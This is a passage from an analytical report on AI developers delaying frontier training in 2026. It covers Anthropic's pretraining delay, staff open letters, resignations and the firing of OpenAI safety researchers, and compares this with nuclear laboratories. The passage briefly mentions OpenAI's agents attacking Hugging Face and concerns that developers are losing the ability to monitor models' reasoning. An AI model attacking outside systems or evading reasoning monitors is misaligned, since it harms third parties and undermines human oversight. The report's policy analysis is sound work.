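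These dates leave the length of the delay uncertain. A delay of exactly six weeks would end in January only if Anthropic had planned to start on or after 20 November. A run planned for 1 November and moved to 1 January would be almost nine weeks late. Anthropic has not published the original or the new start date. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

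Anthropic had told investors about a similar delay five weeks earlier. In the S-1 it filed on 26 October, it said it had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new base model by over a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the announcement, treats this as the same delay, and the similar descriptions make that likely. If so, Anthropic made the decision before the run was due to begin, which spared the pretraining team the larger loss of abandoning a half-trained model.

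The two documents give slightly different reasons. NDTV reported that the filing mentioned protecting the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay gives the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. A prospectus concentrates on business risks, so the filing may have left out alignment even if it was a reason from the beginning. But the difference affects what Anthropic would need to show before it restarted. Security engineers could demonstrate that a cluster was better protected, but nobody can measure a model's alignment before training it, so at most Anthropic could show that it had improved its data, methods and tests.

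Some coverage focused on another restriction that Amodei announced at the same time, a pause in releases, as in the headlines *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it completed more testing. Models already on sale stayed available, including two that Anthropic had released on 9 November.

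Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how short American developers' leads are. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches is less impressed, noting that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for far longer, from February to June. But a company that holds back a finished model loses sales while its researchers may still be able to use the model, whereas a company that delays pretraining has no new base model to use or sell when the delay ends.

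### Staff transfers and continued research

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its frontier teams to safety and security work. Rojas said these moves were "for the indefinite future", so they were not just until January. The company was now moving more than 100 others.

It is hard to tell how much this weakened the frontier teams without knowing their size. A hundred people would be a third of a group of 300 but a tenth of a group of 1,000. Some of those who moved were senior, which suggests that the transfers hurt the teams, because an experienced leader may be harder to replace than several junior engineers.

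According to Mathur, Anthropic set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei said was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The total does not show how many of the issues were serious, but it suggests that security engineers had a lot of work.

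Some of the alignment work is harder to separate from preparations for the next model. Anthropic was improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Removing harmful or misleading material from the data may make the model from the delayed run better aligned, and perhaps more capable. Anthropic was also assessing whether significant new algorithms were safe, and whether people could monitor the resulting models, before using those algorithms in training. This review could restrict frontier research for longer than the delay if the reviewers can reject a method that the pretraining team wants.

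Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Suppose, using invented numbers, that small experiments normally produce half of Anthropic's progress and that staff transfers reduce this research by a fifth. Over six weeks, the experiments would produce as much progress as the company usually makes in 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 weeks. Anthropic would therefore lose about 3.6 weeks of progress, compared with three if nobody had moved.

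Small experiments produce new training methods that a thief could use to build their own model, even though the weights they create are less valuable than a frontier model's. Anthropic evidently sees this danger, because it plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Until it does, continued experiments add to the secrets held on less protected systems.

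In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing the growth of capabilities. Continued research would partly defeat a delay meant mainly for that purpose, but in November he gave a different main reason for this delay and said openly that the research would recover some of the time. His reason and his openness make the continued research easier to defend, but the recovered time means that the delay slowed Anthropic by less than six weeks.

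### The 14-day wait

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". The wait begins after training and covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company could lengthen it.

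If capability researchers also have to wait for clearance, and both periods begin when training ends, the rule adds 14 − *c* days to their wait, where *c* is the number of days clearance takes. With a 10-day clearance, the rule adds four days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, those four days would delay research by two days. With a clearance of two weeks or more, the rule adds nothing. Anthropic had already limited one frontier model's internal deployment while it did more testing, so such a wait could happen in practice.

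Like the automatic checker for cheating discussed earlier, a safety project done during the wait could later help train a more capable successor. A strict version of the rule would therefore restrict how staff use the project's results as well as the model. Staff would also need to know whether the rule covered checkpoints saved before training ended, which might already be good enough to help with research.

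Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge the boundary between safety and capability work, but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the model's use. Such a log would be fairly easy to produce because software can record which projects call a model. Judging whether each project's stated purpose was accurate would take more work and some technical knowledge.

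### Was the delay a real pause?

The continued research could have been a sensible use of the time, a concession to technical teams, or a developer's ordinary work between large runs. These explanations can overlap, since leaders might choose a period when a delay would barely set them back and still use the time well.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the gap might be normal, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its staff and chips for post-training. This is plausible, since Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, and post-training them would have occupied some of the same people and chips. Anthropic may also have been waiting for its restricted clusters to be ready, in which case it could have described an unavoidable wait as a choice.

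Other commenters doubted that Anthropic would invent a pause. One expected an employee to expose the lie, and another thought the company would be risking its reputation for very little. The prospectus is stronger evidence, because a company can face legal action over a false statement to investors. Even Tech Trenches, which accuses Anthropic of using safety warnings for publicity, accepts for this reason that the company probably did postpone something. But the filing does not establish that the run would otherwise have started on time. Large technical projects often start late, and a company could honestly report a delay that did it little harm.

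Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic has repeatedly issued warnings close to product launches and financing. Anthropic's essay, for example, appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches concedes it has no proof that anyone timed the warnings deliberately. The timing could explain why Anthropic published the essay when it did, but it is poor evidence about whether the delay was real, because the company had already disclosed the delay in October.

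The evidence for a concession is weaker. The pretraining team benefited from permission to continue small experiments, and a 14-day wait restricts capability research much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A team resisting the delay might have asked for both the permission and the shorter wait. But Anthropic also took more than 100 people, including some leaders, away from the teams that would have asked. Research units trying to protect their staff would probably have resisted that most strongly.

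Anthropic's leaders also had their own reasons to limit the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does. The delay of more than a month described in the same filing is a small exception. Executives who held these views would have wanted small-scale research to continue even if no researcher had asked.

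The simplest explanation is that Anthropic postponed a planned run, improved its security and continued the research its leaders considered compatible with the delay. The transfers and the new clusters support this, since neither would have been necessary for an ordinary gap between runs. How much the company gave up is much less certain.

### Records that could settle the question

Anthropic could provide better evidence from records that it probably already keeps. The three explanations predict different things about them.

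| Record | Sensible use of the time | Concession to technical units | Normal gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster bookings from before the decision | Chips reserved for a November start | Chips reserved for a November start | Chips needed for other work, or not yet ready |
| Computing jobs during the delay | Safety work, and small experiments within a fixed limit | Experiments that grow towards the size of the delayed run | Post-training similar to that after earlier runs |
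| Staff assignments | People do new work until the security tasks are finished | People continue their old work under new titles, or return early | Movements similar to those after earlier runs |
| Requests and approvals | Leaders choose what continues and record why | A research team asks for exceptions and leaders agree | No special approval |

The size of a developer's largest computing jobs would reveal more about a pause than its total computing use. Final training runs took only a small share of the research budgets that Denain and Wu examined, so the total might barely fall even during a pause. A hundred experiments that each use 1% of a cluster consume as much computing power as two that each use half of it, but the two large jobs are much closer to a frontier run.

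The job titles of transferred staff could also be misleading. A reviewer would need to compare the work that a sample of these staff did in October and December, using code changes, meeting records and the projects for which they ran computing jobs. If a pretraining engineer had moved to an alignment team but was still testing the same methods at the same scale, the transfer would have changed little. Interviews would help explain ambiguous cases if managers were not present.

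Requests and approvals would be the best evidence of a concession, because a company can continue the same experiment for different reasons. An email from the head of pretraining would show that the team had asked for an exception, and the chief executive's reply could show whether the technical argument was persuasive or the aim was to prevent resignations. Computing logs alone could not show the motive.

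METR has already had some access of this kind. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. They estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the estimate. METR's visit also ended before the month when the delayed run was due to start.

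Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a company's safety practices from within. They could inspect the October bookings and confirm when pretraining began, without publishing anything useful to a rival. Anthropic would need to give them records from its capability teams as well as its safety teams.

### Objections from research and infrastructure teams

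The articles by Mathur, Rojas and WPXI on the pretraining delay, and Nolan's September article on the summer pauses, do not report an objection from any research or infrastructure team. They rely largely on company announcements, which would rarely mention an objection, so a team may have objected in private. Anthropic's continued research and short wait do not show that a team objected, because leaders could have chosen both without pressure from staff.

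Nolan's article includes only one comment from an apparent employee of either company, and it favours more restraint. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the summer pauses might be a success for an open letter on slowing AI development, which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed. Roon wanted the companies to act before an incident next time.

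## Testimony and petitions: staff who press for or against a slowdown

Outsiders learn the views of AI developers' staff mainly from open letters, leaked messages and public resignations. In 2026 most of this testimony came from people who wanted more caution. The largest staff revolt at an AI developer, in 2023, was about who should run the company.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to leave otherwise for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped dismiss Altman. Altman returned after five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept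 a seat.

Employees had several reasons to sign, and the number of signatures doesn't show how common each one was. Many were loyal to Altman. The letter also accused the directors of incompetence and of telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and had little wish to work for Microsoft.

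The revolt is poor evidence of opposition to a pause, because the board had not ordered one. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had himself argued for slower AI development, so some employees may have feared what he would do, but their letter did not raise that concern.

The revolt showed how much power staff have when nearly all of them can leave together and a rival is ready to hire them. A board that ordered an unpopular pause could face the same threat, as the exit argument predicts. But employees might not go that far over a delay of a few weeks, since in 2023 they stood to lose their chief executive, their share sale and perhaps the company.

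### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

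The letter therefore asks for the means to slow down later, without asking any company to stop training. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

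OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI employees who signed were supporting a text that their company had influenced and then praised. The letter is therefore weak evidence of internal dissent and better evidence that leaders and some of their staff agreed on a modest request.

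### How many employees signed, and who they were

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatories on the evening of the launch by its headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Headcount | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
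| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are approximate because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and the headcounts include people in sales, recruitment and other work far from training. The Google figure is probably too high, because Trask compared signatories from all of Google with the headcount of DeepMind alone. For example, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day, includes a security officer from Google Cloud.

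Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, later guessed that the 1,386 signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. That would mean a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, well below Trask's figure for just three companies. Using his headcounts, the signatories would be at most 5.3% of staff, so on either estimate the great majority of employees did not sign.

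Those who did sign were probably not typical. Almost half worked at Anthropic, where signing was safe and perhaps helpful because the chief executive had signed too. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and he noticed that staff from xAI were missing. People who already worried about the risks had more reason to read the letter and sign it. Signing required little sacrifice, since the letter called for government action and not for changes to their own projects. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers or colleagues, while others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

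The list also includes people whose work a pause would stop. At least five OpenAI signatories had "pretraining" in their job titles, and two of them held lead positions. One pretraining employee, David Clyde, commented that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. Both men were speaking against their own interest, which counts against the simple view that people's positions follow from their jobs.

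### Disagreement among the signatories

Seventy people left public comments on launch day, and they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that developers had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

Others signed with reservations:

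- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.
- Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.
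- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules to their own advantage.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that slowing down should not mean less research. She wanted the industry to direct more of its capabilities towards safety.

Atwood's reading would let a developer keep all its researchers and chips working, as long as it declared a different purpose for the work. If many signatories share that reading, some could resist leaders who later ordered a real halt, despite having signed a letter about slowing down.

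*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy said after signing that they were "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause or an endless series of regulatory hurdles. The signatures therefore show support for preparing to slow down, while comments like these show views on actually doing so.

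### Researchers' influence on company policy

Staff had more direct influence over a political donation planned by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used leaked messages from the company's internal chat system. His account begins about four months before the donation fell through, on 1 June, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed employees a blog post before publication.

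Leaked messages are useful because their writers did not prepare them for the public. But whoever leaks them chooses which ones a reporter sees, and a set of messages about a successful protest may leave out employees who supported Brockman or did not care.

Curi reports that researchers and other employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's change of position on regulation. The company had opposed regulation and candidates who favoured it, but later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged plenty of internal debate but said the company's policy ultimately followed from what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to public hostility towards AI and now hoped to shape rules they could no longer prevent. Staff pressure, the technology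 and public hostility all pushed in the same direction, so nobody can say how much the staff achieved.

The researchers have power because they are scarce. Curi reports that competition for the best of them had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Here the exit argument favours restrictions, because leaders who fear departures have a reason to accept them. She adds that researchers at Anthropic complicated its negotiations with the Pentagon.

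People outside the companies disagree about whether this influence is welcome. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Neither the donation nor the state bills would have stopped a training run. Researchers can support an audit law without risking their work or stock, so we can't infer from these victories how the same people would respond to a long pause.

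### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year, partly for its reputation on safety. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon had signed the July letter, but his resignation went much further. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

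Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to build the technology first because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers chose measured language for the press but admitted to fear in private, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported.

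Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. According to the Greek news site Insider, in *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, Hubinger's reply also put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

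Coxon gave up his job to make this statement and had worked in the kind of team that a pause would affect most, which makes him more credible about his own beliefs. His statement is weaker evidence of what most of his colleagues thought, since he knew only some of them and may have talked most with those who shared his worries. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's account of the risk, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to keep working.

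He left both companies wanting more caution, which also complicates the exit argument. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described him as among the first to quit Anthropic over the risks of AI. Several others had left OpenAI and other developers for that reason in recent years. These departures are too few to change how fast a large company trains models, but they can change what its leaders must answer for in public.

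In the same week, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes this account to anonymous people who heard him.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR, which reviewed the incident from outside.

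All three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working closely with outside researchers. Korbak said the only reason the company gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Researchers monitor this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and some new model designs make that harder.

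According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email, and that she replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

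On 8 October they published a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, denying that they were the source of a press report about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had opened one sensitive email by accident and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety specialists. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts.

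OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. They said the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. The company also said it agreed with the letter about monitoring and was completing contracts with outside assessors. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not disclose the specific violations.

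The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Both sides agree that the researchers shared information with outsiders or handled internal material, but they disagree about whether the company had authorised it. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private for legal reasons, so OpenAI's reluctance to give details does not prove that its reasons were a pretext, but it does prevent anyone from checking them. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may find real violations by looking more closely at employees who have become troublesome. An independent reviewer could test this by comparing the three cases with OpenAI's treatment of other people who broke the same rules.

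OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, said he received a formal warning after sending the board a memo about weak security. Two such cases make suspicion more reasonable, but both accounts come from former employees with a grievance, and each needs its own evidence.

Whatever its cause, the dismissal may make other employees more careful. Before the dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI says it encourages criticism, but employees now have to guess which conversations with outsiders are safe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that nobody still at the company had commented on the dispute. Their silence could reflect caution, but it could also mean that they accept the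 company's explanation or do not know enough to comment.

### Staff who oppose slowing down

Employees who oppose a slowdown have made far fewer public statements. Apart from those of the reluctant signatories of the July letter, the clearest come from a 2025 online discussion in which employees of several developers responded to calls for a halt.

One OpenAI employee felt good about accelerating AI because it would help more people. This person rejected a pause, arguing that it would deprive people of those benefits, break promises and create a "compute overhang", in which unused computing power would accumulate and allow a sudden jump in capability once the pause ended. The same employee thought the chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades was tiny, but would happily support a ban, agreed in advance, on dangerous forms of it. Someone else opposed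 a ban or pause but defended a colleague's right to call for one at OpenAI.

The overhang argument depends on what a restriction covers. If companies kept buying chips during a pause in training, they could do larger training runs afterwards. A restriction that also covered chips would reduce the overhang, although researchers could still develop better algorithms to use later.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave different reasons for declining to support a halt in public. The researcher thought that a global ban had almost no chance politically, that governments would probably implement it badly, and that the alignment problem was not hopeless without one. The researcher also expected public advocacy either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence inside the company. Employees who said inflammatory things on a podcast would lose permission to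 speak to the media, the researcher thought, and might be fired if they then repeatedly ignored instructions.

Critics answered that policymakers misread this silence. If safety researchers never say they would prefer everyone to stop, officials may conclude that the people closest to the technology find the race acceptable. The critics thought even a dozen respected employees speaking plainly could make such views easier to express. The DeepMind researcher doubted this, because safety staff disagree among themselves, so their statements would look like one more argument between experts. The researcher was more willing to make the case in internal memos, where it would create less trouble and might persuade more people.

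One Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities thought a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be better than the current race, but was not campaigning for one in 2025 because there was too little political will. The employee stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed valuable, and would probably have quit if many people at rival companies had felt the same way. An outsider who knew only the employee's job and public silence would have misjudged their views.

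In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and the rest chose the speed at the time. The sample extended well beyond the staff of frontier developers, and the survey predates the advances and security incidents of 2026. No comparable public survey of frontier developers' staff seems to exist.

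The leaks likewise contain little evidence about resistance to a pause. They cover a political donation and Altman's remarks to his staff, and neither includes a research team asking its leaders to cancel or shorten a halt in training. Opponents of a pause may also have had little reason to speak, since they can do their jobs while training continues. They would need to object only when a pause threatened their own project, and they could do that in a private meeting.

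### What silence can conceal

At OpenAI, 3.3% of employees signed the letter, but this doesn't show how many supported it, because some supporters may not have signed. Support would be about 10% of the staff if one supporter in three signed, and about 66% if one in 20 did.

Fear is one reason supporters of a slowdown may not sign a petition. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Other supporters may have been busy, disliked the wording or never seen the petition. Fear can also keep opponents quiet. An engineer who thinks pacing is foolish may not say so at a company whose chief executive has publicly endorsed it.

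Peer pressure can also inflate the number of signatures, as it may have done at OpenAI in 2023, when 91% of staff signed. Comparing that figure with the 3.3% who signed in 2026 doesn't show how much staff cared about each issue, because the 2023 letter concerned an emergency in which every signature strengthened a threat, while the 2026 letter asked a government to begin a long project.

An anonymous survey of a random sample would give better evidence if an outside organisation ran it and published the response rate. It would need to ask separately about preparing for a slowdown, slowing down together with rivals, and stopping the respondent's own project while rivals continued, because someone could easily support the first and oppose the last.

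Employees might still worry that managers could identify them. A technique called randomised response reduces that risk. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A single "yes" therefore reveals little about the person. If *y* is the share of all respondents who say yes, the estimated share whose true answer is yes is 2*y* − 1. With 65% answering yes, the estimate would be 30%. The coin makes the estimate less precise, so the survey would need a larger sample. But researchers could use this method to ask a pretraining team whether its members had privately argued against a pause.

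## Comparison: how government agencies and companies resist differently

Employees of AI companies can sign petitions, publish their doubts and take jobs with competitors. People who design nuclear warheads for a government have much less freedom to do these things. They may be just as eager to protect their programme, but they are likely to do it in different ways.

### Seven differences

No government is known to have paused a frontier training programme of its own. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from each side's incentives and from the nuclear and biological cases.

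| Feature | Government agency | Company | Resistance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Budget from the legislature, usually yearly | Customers, investors and lenders | Agency: alternative uses. Company: open opposition |
| Ownership of results | The state | The company, whose staff often hold stock | Agency: retained capabilities. Company: open opposition |
| Staff mobility | Few other employers for secret skills | Rivals eager to hire | Agency: retained capabilities. Company: open opposition, with a threat to leave |
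| Secrecy | Classification, enforced by criminal law | Trade secrets, which often leak | Alternative uses, especially in agencies |
| Authority to halt | President or legislature | Chief executive or board; a government needs a law | Agency: retained capabilities. Company: lobbying and exemptions |
| Outside inspection | Auditors and legislators with clearance | Evaluators the company invites | Alternative uses, wherever inspection is weak |
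| Exposure to rivals | Foreign states | Other developers, often only months apart | Agency: retained capabilities. Company: open opposition to pausing alone |

A government unit that stops work may have little to show when legislators next vote on its budget, so it needs another purpose quickly. A chief executive can pay an idle team for as long as the company has cash, but releasing a model late delays sales, which gives finance and sales staff a reason to oppose the pause outright.

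A warhead designer cannot sell a design or take it to a competitor. If he leaves, the government loses a skill that is hard to replace, so his managers can argue that the government should pay to keep him. When an AI researcher leaves, a rival may gain what her employer loses, so her managers can argue that the pause on frontier training should end.

Government staff can rarely refuse a direct order from a president, so they do most of their bargaining before he signs it, often through allies in the legislature. The weapons laboratories obtained the safeguards that accompanied the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty this way. Staff at a company can try to persuade their chief executive, and the company can lobby against any law that would overrule her.

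Secrecy helps government agencies' alternative-use proposals because outsiders have to trust the declared purpose, as they did with Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program run under civilian cover. Companies also keep secrets, but outsiders can learn about their work from employees who talk to reporters.

### The weapons laboratories as a mixed case

Los Alamos and Livermore had features of both government agencies and companies. The government paid for their work, the University of California managed them under contract, and their directors advised presidents on whether to restrict that work. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), described his visits to both in FAS's *Public Interest Report* of June 1978. FAS supported a complete test ban, so his account is not neutral.

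The two laboratories competed almost like companies. Livermore received about 60% of their combined weapons funding, and managers at each expected to cut staff if the other took a contract. Los Alamos employed 6,000 people in a town of 20,000, so dismissals would have been painful. Los Alamos also looked for customers. In 1973 its director, Agnew, told a congressional committee that a small group there was "working very aggressively" to interest the Defense Department in a weapon that Stone identified as the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation.

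After meeting Michael May, a former director of Livermore, Stone wrote that the laboratory had apparently felt obliged to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff it would resist a complete test ban that the Chiefs were ready to accept. If so, the contractor defended testing more firmly than the military it served. May presented this resistance as a painful necessity because he thought a ban would create doubts about forces that neither side could give up.

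Stone also asked whether a ban would be useful because it would close the Soviet weapons laboratories. Agnew saw "not much" value in that, and the head of weapons work at Los Alamos and Livermore's bomb designers saw none. If fear of Soviet progress had been their main reason for testing, they should have counted closing the Soviet laboratories as a benefit, unless they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Their answers suggest that they cared at least as much about keeping their own laboratories working.

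The university did little to restrain them. Charles Schwartz, who campaigned against the arrangement, argued that the university did not supervise the laboratories at all and that its nominal control protected them from supervision by anyone else. An eight-person committee, which included an assistant director from each laboratory, unanimously recommended that the university continue to manage the laboratories. A majority attached conditions, including a board of overseers that would meet twice a year at each laboratory and publish reports.

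By then, about half of Los Alamos's work was outside weapons, much of it in energy. Having this other work might have made a ban easier to bear, but the head of weapons work said it also helped his programme by attracting people who worked on both weapons and civilian projects. Civilian projects can therefore keep a restricted team together.

### What governments have sought to keep for AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about limits on how people use a finished model, not limits on which models developers can build. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and its Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully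 autonomous weapons.

During talks to renew the contract in early 2026, the department asked Anthropic to remove both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign competitors. Anthropic went to court, claiming that the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

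In this dispute the company imposed the restriction and the government resisted it. The public pressure came from the president and the defence secretary. Military users or technical offices may have asked privately for the change, but the published account includes no such request. Technical staff at Anthropic seem to have pushed for restriction, since researchers there complicated later attempts to reach a deal. Curi reported that any agreement the leading developers make with Washington will have to satisfy their top scientists.

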